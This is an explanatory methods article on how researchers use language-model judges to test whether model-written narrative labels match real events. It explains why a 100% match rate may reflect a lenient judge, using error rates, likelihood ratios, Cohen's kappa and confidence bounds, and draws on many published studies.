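# Perfect scores when a language model judges whether generated narratives match real events: what they show and how to test them

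## How a model checks generated narratives against real events

A year of social media posts, or a newspaper's archive, is more text than a research team can read. Many teams now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do part of the reading. Software sorts the texts into groups, and for each group the model writes a narrative label, a short statement of what the texts say or which event they concern. To check whether the labels correspond to anything that happened, the team can pair each one with an event description, a reference text about a real event, and ask a language model whether the two match. A model in that role is called a model judge, and the share of pairs it accepts is the match rate.

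The match rate is an estimate of the true fit rate, the share of pairs that really match under the team's stated criterion, which can't be observed directly. A match rate of 100% is hard to interpret because it could come from a flawless set of labels or from a judge that marks every pair as a match.

In an invented example, a team collects a year of posts from one country, and software sorts them into 40 groups. A language model writes a label for each group. The team then finds the week in which each group had the most posts, and has the same model write an event description from that week's news. The team pairs each group's label with its event description and asks the model whether the two are related. The model answers "match" for all 40 pairs. In one pair, the label is "Residents blame the water company for the flooding", and the description is of a reservoir wall that gave way in March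 after the operator had postponed repairs. Almost every step that led to this apparent match involved a choice that could have raised the score.

### From texts to labels

Researchers call the first half of the procedure narrative mining. In *DiNaM*, Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues (2025) mined disinformation narratives from 10,493 articles by European fact-checking organisations. A language model picked out the articles in which every reviewed claim was false. It then extracted the false claims, checked each against its article and repeated the extraction for any that failed, which left 12,286 claims. Another model turned each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar claims. Finally, a language model wrote one narrative of at most 15 words for each cluster.

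The source of the texts makes a match more likely. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) applies a similar pipeline to about 1.26 million posts. Two thirds of these came from searching X for the names of German members of parliament in the weeks before the February 2025 election. Labels from such a corpus will almost inevitably relate to German politics, so a judge asked only whether a label relates to some political event of that winter will mostly say yes. Those answers will mostly be correct but uninformative.

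Schneider and colleagues also tried six settings for the minimum cluster size. A minimum of 100 posts gave 118 clusters, and a minimum of 1,000 gave 24. The labels for the broader groups were slightly more alike, with the average distance in meaning between labels falling from 0.32 to 0.29. The team settled on a minimum of 400 posts, which gave 41 clusters. Broad groups tend to get broad labels, which could fit more events.

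The labelling prompt can instead make labels more specific. Schneider and colleagues told their model to name the core claim, the enemy and the manipulative angle, which forces some detail into each label. By contrast, *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) reproduces a description that a model wrote from only a narrative's title. It covers the European Union's "positive impact on global affairs throughout 2020", and also mentions healthcare equity, economic resilience, human rights and cultural heritage. It is hard to think of an EU event from that year that it would exclude. Some pipelines, including *NTLRAG* (2026), also validate and refine their labels before anyone scores them.

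### Event descriptions and pairs

Ideally, the event description comes from someone who never saw the labels. DiNaM gets fairly close to this. Sosnowski and colleagues compared its output with about 200 narratives written by experts, measuring the similarity of the two sets' embeddings instead of using a yes-or-no judge. DiNaM scored 0.73, against 0.59 and 0.55 for two general-purpose methods on the same articles. Some of that lead may come from form rather than content, because DiNaM's 15-word limit was based on the reference set, where most narratives are about that short.

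*SoMe* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents on social media, is further from the ideal. GPT-4o, equipped with web search, wrote summaries of 200 trending events from each topic's keywords. Human reviewers pointed out errors and had the model try again, and 154 summaries were kept. This is good practice for a benchmark, but in a matching check it would remove the events that models describe badly, which are probably also the ones where a label is most likely to be wrong. The invented team moved even further from the ideal by having one model write both sides of every pair.

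The choice of pairs matters at least as much. The invented team paired each label only with the event it was supposed to fit, so no pair was expected to fail. Other designs include wrong pairs. *Event-aware analysis of cross-city visitor flows using large language models* (2025) used keywords to search social media for posts about public events. Keyword search also returns irrelevant posts, so a model compared each event's title, type and summary with a post's text, location tags and hashtags to filter them out.

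*Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) tests matchers on a set of human-labeled transcripts in which only about 24% of the cases are true matches. It scores each matcher by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true matches) with recall (the share of true matches that the matcher accepts). The best language model reached 0.847. A judge that accepted every pair would score 100% on the 40 invented pairs, but on this test set it would have perfect recall and only about 24% precision, for an F1 of about 0.39.

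A team must also decide how many event descriptions to compare each label with. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong pair in ten, and its errors are independent. A label that fits no event then has a 10% chance of passing when it is compared with a single description. If the label counts as matched when the judge accepts it for any of 40 descriptions, its chance of passing is $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or 98.5%. Real errors are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of descriptions.

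*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used a forced-choice test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote labels for 64 clusters of text. The judge then received a text from outside the labelling sample, along with all 64 labels, and had to pick one. It picked the right label 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This is far better evidence that the labels are specific than a score of 100% without forced choice, because each correct answer meant passing over 63 alternatives.

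### What counts as a match

A language model is useful as a judge because the same answer can be worded in different ways. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model answers "the FBI". A program that compares strings may mark this correct answer wrong, while a language model treats the two as the same. A match is easy to define for names but not for a narrative and an event, so the prompt has to specify what the judge should accept.

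A label meets a loose criterion if it is related to the event, while a strict criterion requires it to identify that specific event and get its particulars right. For the flood description, the label "People are losing faith in public services" would meet the loose criterion but fail the strict one, because it would fit a rail strike or a hospital scandal equally well.

The clearest example of a strict judging prompt comes from a study of research topics, not events. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems a research field that had matured by 2024 and asked them to name the early, little-noticed directions that had fed into it. A judge compared the answers with 66 directions that human researchers had validated. Its instructions allowed a match only if both phrases named "the same specific research topic", though one could be a rewording or abbreviation of the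 other. They ruled out pairs that were "merely related, adjacent, complementary" or only from the same broad field. Under these instructions, "parameter-efficient finetuning" matches "parameter-efficient tuning", but "benchmark contamination and data leakage" does not match "privacy leakage in NLP models", because the first is about test questions getting into the training data and the second is about private data getting out. A prompt that asked only whether two topics were related could easily have accepted both pairs.

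Under the strict judge, no system scored above 10.1% on F1. When Zhou and colleagues scored the same predictions by embedding similarity, all seven systems got between 81% and 88%. Part of that gap arises because the prompt asked for at least ten predictions per list, while the lists held about two validated directions on average, so most predictions had nothing to match. But even on a more forgiving measure, which ignores surplus predictions and counts only the share of validated directions that the top ten covered, the best system reached just 18.5%. The judge came from a different model family than the systems under test and the model that helped build the reference set, and human annotators using the same criterion gave similarly low scores.

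BackTrend compares a strict judge with an embedding measure, which is not quite the same as comparing a strict prompt with a loose one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested the effect of the prompt itself in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, where ten models judged the accuracy of answers using 600 question-and-answer pairs. Detailed prompts lowered leniency, a judge's tendency to accept what it should reject, by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much. Two teams could therefore use judges of about equal accuracy and still report very different match rates for the same labels.

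When the criterion is a numerical cut-off, a team can at least base it on human judgement. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) uses embedding similarity to compare events generated by a language model with the true ones. A history undergraduate marked generated events as similar or different, and the paper uses the cut-off that best reproduced those marks. This method only works if the student can answer "different", because 40 "similar" marks alone would not show where to set the cut-off.

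### Measuring the judge

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answers when asked again about the same pairs. Its answers are valid if they track what they are supposed to measure, which here means that the pairs it accepts are the ones that really match. A judge can be reliable without being valid. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

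Two rates measure a judge's validity. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real matches that the judge accepts, so a judge that accepts 18 of 20 real matches has a rate of 90%. The false match rate is the share of wrong pairs that it accepts. If the same judge accepts 5 of 20 wrong pairs, its false match rate is 25%. A lenient judge has a high false match rate.

Schneider and colleagues published enough data to calculate the true and false positive rates of the filter at the start of their pipeline, which flags manipulative posts. They took 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not, and had a person classify all 200 without seeing the model's answers. Their precision and recall figures imply that the person found 72 manipulative posts, of which the model had flagged 66, and 128 others, of which it had flagged 34. The true positive rate was therefore 92%, and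 the false positive rate, the filter's equivalent of a false match rate, was 27%. Both rates would differ in the full corpus, where flagged posts are much rarer than in this evenly split sample. A test on only the 72 manipulative posts would have made the filter look excellent, because it would not have measured false positives.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what their rates of saying yes would produce by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

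$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judge and a human author gave the same label to 82 of 90 responses (91%). Kappa was 0.813, which implies that they would have agreed a little over half the time by chance. Kappa is much lower for a judge that accepts every pair, even when raw agreement is similar. If the model accepts all 40 invented pairs and a human accepts 36 of them, they agree on 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is zero.

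### Published relatives of the perfect score

A non-exhaustive literature search found no published check in which a model wrote narrative labels and the same model, or one from its family, then matched them to real events at or near 100%. The exact case is therefore hypothetical, and the relevant evidence comes from similar studies. The closest figure is from a simulation of the web forum Voat. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports a counterpart for 99.6% of topics, but it identified matches with an embedding cut-off rather than a model judge.

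*Narrative Shift Detection* (2025), a closer comparison, used a statistical model to find 68 moments when coverage of a topic changed, then used Llama, Meta's language model, to classify each change as a shift in narrative or only in content. Llama classified 60 of the 68 as narrative shifts. Three expert annotators, who discussed every case, classified only 37 that way. Llama therefore found a narrative shift in at least 23 of the 31 cases where the experts found none. It did much better at describing the real shifts, getting 31 of the 37 right.

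## The case for trusting a high match rate

Llama counted far too many narrative shifts, but one model's leniency doesn't make every high score unreliable. Researchers who trust model judges argue that the models can match content that is worded differently, check far more pairs than people could, and on some tasks agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. If the labels are also good, a working pipeline should produce a match rate near 100%.

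### Recognising paraphrase

Older automatic checks count the words two texts share. They would reject the invented flood pair, because the label mentions residents, a water company and flooding, while the description mentions a reservoir wall, an operator and postponed repairs. Most readers would connect the two immediately, and a capable language model probably would too.

In research on question answering, *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared automatic scoring of eight models' answers with human judgements. The three model judges always had a correlation of at least 0.653 with the human judgements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no correlation. Word-based scoring reached only 0.451, even with the most lenient cut-off. In some cases, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers exactly matched the reference wording, so an exact-match test marked them all wrong.

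In *ListQA* (2026), human graders marked 3,313 items in model-written lists as correct or incorrect, and a model judge using the same criteria agreed with them on 92.8% (kappa 0.793). The judge's overall scores were slightly lower than the human ones for all three models tested, which is evidence that model judges don't always inflate results. However, factual list items are easier to mark than a narrative.

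A model judge has less of an advantage over word counting when names are enough to identify most matches. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, many answers were named entities such as people and places. For text-based systems, rankings by word overlap had correlations above 0.85 with human rankings, while a model judge exceeded 0.95 in most conditions. A team whose labels name their events could therefore run a simple keyword check alongside the judge and review the pairs where they disagree.

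Recognising paraphrase raises the true positive rate but doesn't by itself lower the false match rate, because a judge that ignores differences in wording may also miss a difference in fact.

### Checking at scale

One early reason for using models in this way was that manual reading is slow. *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames* (Burghardt, Chen and Lerman, 2024) used GPT-3.5, then a cheap OpenAI model, to analyse influence campaigns, which researchers had mostly studied by hand. The annotations cost $50, and the paper estimates that GPT-4 would have cost 20 times as much.

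Burghardt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 126 past operations that had published descriptions. They didn't have the original posts, so they had GPT-3.5 write ten posts for each operation from its published description. GPT-3.5 then described each operation based on those posts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model called BART judged whether the new descriptions were equivalent to the published ones. By all three models' judgments, agreement was well above the baselines on most questions. The researchers called their results an upper bound because the posts were written from the same descriptions used to check the answers. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early example of models both describing a narrative and checking the description.

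Checking is also fast. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Approaches as Proxies for Mathematical Coherence in Narrative Extraction*, Keith (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate how well sequences of article titles held together as stories. It could rate 1,000 sequences in about 11 minutes with a short prompt, compared with 1.7 hours with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The short prompt was also reliable, giving exactly the same score on repeated runs 81% of the time.

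*Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), a study of labels for search results, makes a stronger claim. It says that in its authors' experience, models beat crowd workers on cost, time, reliability, scalability, flexibility and ease of debugging, and beat experts on all of these except ease of debugging. This comparison comes from practice, not an experiment, but it explains why teams with thousands of pairs rarely go back to doing everything by hand.

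### Agreement with people

Most studies test a language model's verdicts by comparing them with human ones. The study closest to the matching task, *Event-aware analysis of cross-city visitor flows using large language models*, used GPT-4 to filter posts about public events in Hong Kong. To test the filter, the researchers randomly chose 5% of the events in each category and judged the posts by hand. GPT-4 agreed with them about 90% of the time. Disagreements tended to involve posts that people also find difficult, such as those recommending several events at once.

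The sample probably included some wrong pairs, but the paper gives only the overall agreement. If most of the posts were relevant, a judge that accepted every post could have reached the same agreement.

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of agreement with human labels that such a judge could not have achieved. Language models wrote interactive stories of up to 20 steps, and three model judges looked for contradictions. To mark one, a judge had to identify the earlier fact and the claim that conflicted with it, explain why both couldn't be true, and find no event that would explain the change. People who hadn't seen the verdicts labelled 120 held-out stories by the same rules, and the judges' majority verdict agreed with their labels on 85.7% of them.

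Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent stories, was 82.0%. A judge that called every story consistent would score 50%. Chen and colleagues don't give the two rates separately, but neither can exceed 100%, so the judges must have caught at least 64% of the inconsistent stories. The sample left out stories with uncertain verdicts, which probably made the test easier. The task also differs from matching, because the judges compared parts of a story with each other rather than a label with an event. Still, this is good evidence that model judges can reject a narrative that conflicts with the facts they have.

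Neither result is close to perfect, but people don't agree perfectly either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used 1,994 items, none of them narrative-matching pairs, with three human annotations each. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and 27 model judges were within or above the human range.

Agreement is much lower when people judge stories. For *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) collected 200 retellings of short stories in which one event had changed. Three annotators, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each version, rated how logical, rational and complete it was. They also marked the stages of its plot, which gave a score for narrative structure. On average across the four measures, an annotator's scores correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two, and those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.44 with the median of all three.

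This is the most direct support for the claim that a model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the median of three people is steadier than the median of two. Gemini also did better than the average annotator on completeness (0.52 against 0.40) but worse on rationality (0.39 against 0.46). Two smaller judges averaged 0.30 or less, so the result doesn't apply to every model. The results suggest that stronger models make better judges, and models have improved a lot since GPT-4 judged the Hong Kong posts.

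Correlation is the wrong measure for a match rate, though. A judge that rated every story one point too high would have the same correlation with people as one that got the level right, but in a yes-or-no check, that extra point could make it count borderline wrong pairs as matches. Liu and colleagues did not test whether Gemini rejected wrong pairs, and matching people at 0.40 is a fairly low standard when careful readers disagree so much. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that labelling by models is not yet always a reliable substitute for expert annotation on narrative tasks.

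A team can also use human verdicts to calibrate its measure, as *Critical Confabulation* did with its history student's labels. Embedding similarity reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 with the cut-off that best fitted those labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "similar" and "different", so a measure that called everything similar could get no more than 0.5. The measure could therefore reject as well as accept, although it was tested on the same labels used to set the cut-off. With that cut-off, no model reconstructed more than 59.7% of the missing events correctly. These results support calibrating a measure against human verdicts, but they are weak evidence of how well a prompted judge would do, because the measure was an embedding model.

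### Good labels

A high match rate also requires good labels, and models can write them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Narrative Topic Labeling*, Piper and Wu (2025) used 50 news articles and 50 passages from nineteenth-century novels. Four language models and a student annotator each suggested a topic label for every text. Each of 200 crowdworkers then read one text and ranked its five labels, shown in random order, from best (1) to worst (5).

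For the novels, the human labels ranked last, with an average rank of 3.23, and those from Google's Gemma 2 ranked first, with 2.25. For news, the human labels averaged 2.79, within the models' range of 2.40 to 2.84, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Readers of the news articles generally preferred specific labels, such as "prostate cancer" over "health awareness", and the models' labels were often more specific than the students'. This partly addresses the concern that models write labels vague enough to fit anything.

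But these were topic keywords, and "prostate cancer" fits thousands of articles. The crowdworkers also had to rank all five labels and couldn't reject any, so even five bad labels would have produced a winner. Piper and Wu measured which labels people preferred, not whether a label matches a particular event.

*Critical Confabulation* provides better evidence that nearly all of a model's statements about events can be right. OpenAI's o3 read archival documents about little-known figures in Black history and wrote a timeline for each person, with one sentence per event and citations to the documents. Three experts in African American studies checked a validation set of 30 and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct.

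Here people gave the near-perfect score, so a lenient model judge can't explain it. But the model was given the relevant documents, which made its task easier than inferring an event from social media posts. The experts also found that only 66.7% of the timelines included the person's most significant events. A match rate would not reveal such omissions, because it covers only the labels the model wrote.

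### When a perfect score is unsurprising

With few pairs, a perfect score is likely even when the pipeline makes occasional mistakes. If each pair independently has a 95% chance of passing, ten pairs will all pass with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For 40 pairs, the probability falls to about 13%. Ten matches out of ten are therefore no cause for alarm, but they don't show that the error rate is zero.

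It also helps if the events are easy to tell apart. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) tested models on several sorting tasks. The best model was 98.7% accurate at sorting entries from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, into 14 categories. The best accuracy at sorting news articles into only four topics was 91.3%. The overlap between categories evidently mattered more than their number. Few people would confuse a plant with a film, but a report on a technology company's profits could go under business or technology.

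Heavy reporting should make matching easier still, because the labelling model has many texts that repeat the same names and details. If a team used eight events that each dominated a country's news for a week, including a general election, an earthquake and a royal wedding, the labels would probably name the events, and any competent judge should accept all eight pairs.

A team may only want to catch gross failures, such as a bug that shifts the event descriptions down by one row, so that a wedding narrative is paired with an earthquake label. Most pairs would then fail, so eight matches out of eight would show that this hadn't happened. The perfect score is harmless as long as the team presents it as evidence that the pipeline ran properly, not as the accuracy of the labels.

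That use depends on the judge rejecting crude mismatches. To test this, Keith built 60 false narratives by mixing news about protests in Cuba with scientific papers on data visualisation. GPT-4.1 gave them average scores of 2.0 to 2.4 out of 10, depending on the mixing method, while coherent narratives typically got 6 to 8.

GPT-4.1 did much worse when everything came from the Cuban news collection. Keith compared sequences chosen for coherence with random ones in date order. Given one of each, GPT-4.1 would have favoured the coherent sequence only 59% to 66% of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Keith points out that some of the random sequences may have been coherent anyway, since most of the articles covered the same subject. Coherence was also measured by a mathematical formula rather than by human judgment. The contrast still suggests that a judge can be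 good at catching scrambled files but poor at telling apart narratives from the same week's news. The 40 invented labels, which all come from one country's posts, probably fall between these two cases.

### The judge as a measured instrument

A more moderate position is that a model judge is acceptable once someone has measured its errors. Martinez (2026) defends this view in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of research on getting web content cited by AI search tools, where model judges are common. Martinez accepts a judge as "a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth". For example, a team that knows its judge accepts one wrong pair in ten can correct for that error.

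Martinez recommends using different model families to write the text and to judge it, hiding the experimental condition from the judge, and randomising the order of the versions. People should check a sample that covers the different kinds of case. The team should then report the judge's sensitivity (true positive rate) and specificity (true negative rate), along with the patterns of disagreement. It should also keep at least one measure that needs no judge. For narrative labels, this could be the number of names and dates that also appear in the event description.

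Few of the studies that support model judges meet this standard. The Hong Kong study has a human sample but reports one overall figure, and the story-retelling study reports only correlations. Chen and colleagues come closer by reporting balanced accuracy, which depends on both kinds of error. Keith tested rejection directly, but used average scores and very obvious mismatches. None gives a false match rate for narrative labels paired with the wrong events.

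The invented team therefore has no published error rate it can use. Even if it had one, it would need to test its own judge with its own prompt, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the judge or the prompt can shift leniency by tens of percentage points.

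## What a perfect score can and cannot show

Without the judge's error rates, the invented team can't tell how much its 40 matches out of 40 are worth. A judge can produce a match by accepting a label that fits or by accepting one that doesn't, and the match rate adds the two together:

$$\text{match rate} = (\text{true fit rate} \times \text{true positive rate}) + ((1 - \text{true fit rate}) \times \text{false match rate})$$

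Suppose the judge accepts every right pair and 95% of wrong ones. If only 20 of the 40 labels fit, it will accept those 20 and, on average, 19 of the others, for a match rate of 97.5%. If 38 labels fit, the expected match rate is 99.75%. The second set has nearly twice as many fitting labels, but its score is only 2.25 percentage points higher.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for model judges in general and shows that a judge multiplies any real difference by a factor equal to its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Here the factor is 1 − 0.95, or 0.05, so a gap of 45 points in the true fit rate becomes a gap of 2.25 points in the match rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes the extreme case, in which a judge accepts everything and the score is 100% whatever the truth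 is.

If a score of 100% is wrong, it is too high, because the true rate can't exceed 100%. Lower scores from an imperfect judge can be wrong in either direction. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates the true rate when that rate is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%. A team with human labels for some of its pairs can correct the match rate, although *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

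### How much evidence 40 out of 40 provides

One measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than another. Here, one hypothesis is that each of the invented team's labels has a 95% chance of fitting its event, and the other is that each has only a 50% chance. We assume for now that the judge accepts every correct pair and that all chances are independent.

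If the judge accepts 95% of wrong pairs, a perfect score has probability $0.9975^{40}$, or 0.90, with the good labels and $0.975^{40}$, or 0.36, with the poor ones. The likelihood ratio is only 2.5, so if the team had thought the two hypotheses equally likely, it should now put the probability of the good labels at about 71%. If the judge accepts only 10% of wrong pairs, the ratio is about 4 billion.

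| False match rate | Chance of 40/40 if half the labels fit | Chance of 40/40 if 95% fit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00000000004 | 0.16 | about 4 billion |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 0.36 | about 36,000 |
| 80% | 0.015 | 0.67 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same score can therefore be overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on the judge's false match rate, which can't be worked out from the score. The table gives some support for trusting model judges, because 40 out of 40 would be strong evidence against the poor labels even if the judge accepted half of all wrong pairs. The sceptical argument holds only if the judge is very lenient on this particular set of pairs.

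Poor labels are also much more likely to get a perfect score if the judge's errors are not independent. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of misreading the instructions and accepting everything, and a 90% chance of making no mistakes. Its average false match rate is still 10%, but poor labels get a perfect score whenever it misreads the instructions, or about 10% of the time. Good labels get one about 22% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 billion to about 2. A shared cause of error is quite plausible here because one model judged all 40 pairs using one prompt.

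### Why perfection is suspicious

Real judges also reject some matching pairs. Even if every label were correct, a judge that accepts 96% of matching pairs would score 40 out of 40 only about 20% of the time. A judge that always answers yes gets that score every time, so it is about five times as likely to produce a perfect score. Labelling errors would make a perfect score from the first judge even less likely.

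The judge that accepts 96% of right pairs is more likely to score 39 out of 40 than 40 out of 40 (33% against 20%). A score of 39 would also be more reassuring in one respect, because a single rejection proves that the judge doesn't accept everything. But the judge could still accept 95% of wrong pairs.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. In its first example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so they repeat it. But 1% of pots, half from each country, come from workshops that added the element when making them, and these test positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five in a row, each further positive makes it less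 likely, because a long unbroken run is better explained by an unusual pot than by an unreliable test that happened to be right every time. The probability of a British origin eventually falls back to 50%.

The same calculation applies to police identity parades. If 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty, the probability of guilt can't reach 95%, however many witnesses all pick the suspect. Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict.

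Their method applies directly to the matching check. Suppose the judge normally accepts 96% of right pairs and 10% of wrong ones, but there is a 1% chance that it accepts everything. Before the test, the labels are equally likely to be good or poor. Because of that 1% chance, longer perfect runs are weaker evidence that the labels are good. Ten matches out of 10 raise the probability of good labels to 97%, but 40 out of 40 raise it to only 80%, and 100 out of 100 leave it at 50%. These figures depend on the invented error rates, and long perfect runs would be much less suspicious if the judge accepted 99.9% of right pairs.

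A check can also fail because of a fault outside the model judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 220 because nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule.

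This is a software failure rather than evidence that models are lenient, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases. But the invented team could easily make a similar mistake. For example, its script might record "match" whenever it can't parse the judge's answer. A perfect score is a good reason to read a few raw answers, which would reveal this error.

### What the error bars cover

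A statistical interval around the score may look like a solution. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the observed proportion and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 40 matches out of 40, $p$ is 1 and the standard error is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the formula for this reason, since 40 trials can't establish a rate with complete certainty. They recommend other methods for small samples.

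Because the judge said yes to 40 out of 40 pairs, the team can say with 95% confidence that it would accept at least about 93% of pairs like these. This exact bound, $0.05^{1/40}$, is the lowest underlying rate of saying yes that would still give 40 out of 40 at least 5% of the time.

The interval's lower limit of 93% applies to how often the judge says yes, not to how many labels fit. If the judge accepts 95% of wrong pairs, it will score 40 out of 40 about 13% of the time even when no label fits. The interval then puts no lower limit on the true fit rate. If the judge accepts every right pair and only 10% of wrong ones, the same 93% implies a true fit rate of at least 92%.

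The 93% lower bound also depends on the 40 pairs being independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow when the calculation ignores groups of related questions. Several of the team's labels might concern the same flood. If the 40 pairs covered only eight events, and the judge gave the same answer for every pair about an event, the sample would be equivalent to eight independent pairs and the lower bound would fall to 69%.

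### Agreement with a human rater

The team might instead ask a person to judge the same 40 pairs and report how often the two agree. Kappa was zero when the person accepted 36 of the pairs, and the same happens at any other share below 100%. If the judge always answers yes and the person answers yes to a share $h$ of the pairs, they agree on exactly that share, so $p_o = h$. The agreement expected by chance is the product of their yes rates plus the product of their no rates:

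$$p_e = (1 \times h) + (0 \times (1-h)) = h$$

The numerator of Cohen's kappa, $p_o - p_e$, is therefore zero, whether raw agreement is 60% or 99%. If the person also accepts every pair, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe the reverse of this problem in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The standard way of loading one benchmark, RewardBench, put the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label was always "A" and kappa was 0.000 for every judge. When the researchers randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898. A kappa of zero can therefore occur because every item has the same correct label, or because the judge always gives the same answer.

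On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, a drop of 33 to 41 points for each judge. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can account for only part of this drop. If three labels were equally common, as they assume, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the rest is probably because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average drop was about 10 points.

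Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who classified the left eyes of 60 dogs as acceptable for breeding or not. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they accepted nearly all the eyes. When the researchers rearranged the data so that yes and no were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* goes further and argues that two raters may say yes to most cases because they correctly recognise that most are positive, and that kappa gives them no credit for this expertise.

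For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out where most items should get the same answer. One measure it uses instead is prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the raw agreement rate, minus one. This would be a poor choice for the matching check, because a judge that always answers yes and agrees with a person on 36 of 40 pairs would get a seemingly good score of 0.80 without showing any ability to tell pairs apart.

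A better solution is to report agreement on yes and on no separately, as Kowalska and colleagues also do. The dog examiners had 94% agreement on yes but 22% on no. A judge that always answers yes would have 0% agreement on no, which reveals the problem without any argument about chance.

### Repeatable but wrong

Running the judge again wouldn't settle the matter either, because an always-yes judge is perfectly repeatable.

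Norman and colleagues found real judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge tested. It was also among the most likely to favour an answer because of its position, and swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of items. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and had a smaller but still substantial position bias. Such bias isn't inevitable, since swapping the answers changed the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than 4% of the time. A yes-or-no matching check has no pair of answers to swap, but leniency is the same kind of error because it consistently pushes verdicts in one direction.

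*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction using measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with whether a score reflects the concept behind it. The paper associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity. More data reduces random error but not systematic error. If the team expanded its test from 40 pairs to 4,000, it would know the judge's rate of yes answers very precisely but still not know how lenient the judge is.

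Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before properly testing their validity. Studies mostly checked whether the judges were consistent, or whether their scores correlated with human ones. The second check is only as good as the human scores, and they find that people and models are often given different instructions. Of three studies they examined that used models to rate the fluency of summaries from the same benchmark, only one used the definition given to the human annotators, and it added irrelevant material. "Match" is at least as vague as "fluency", so a person and a model could easily agree on most pairs while applying different criteria.

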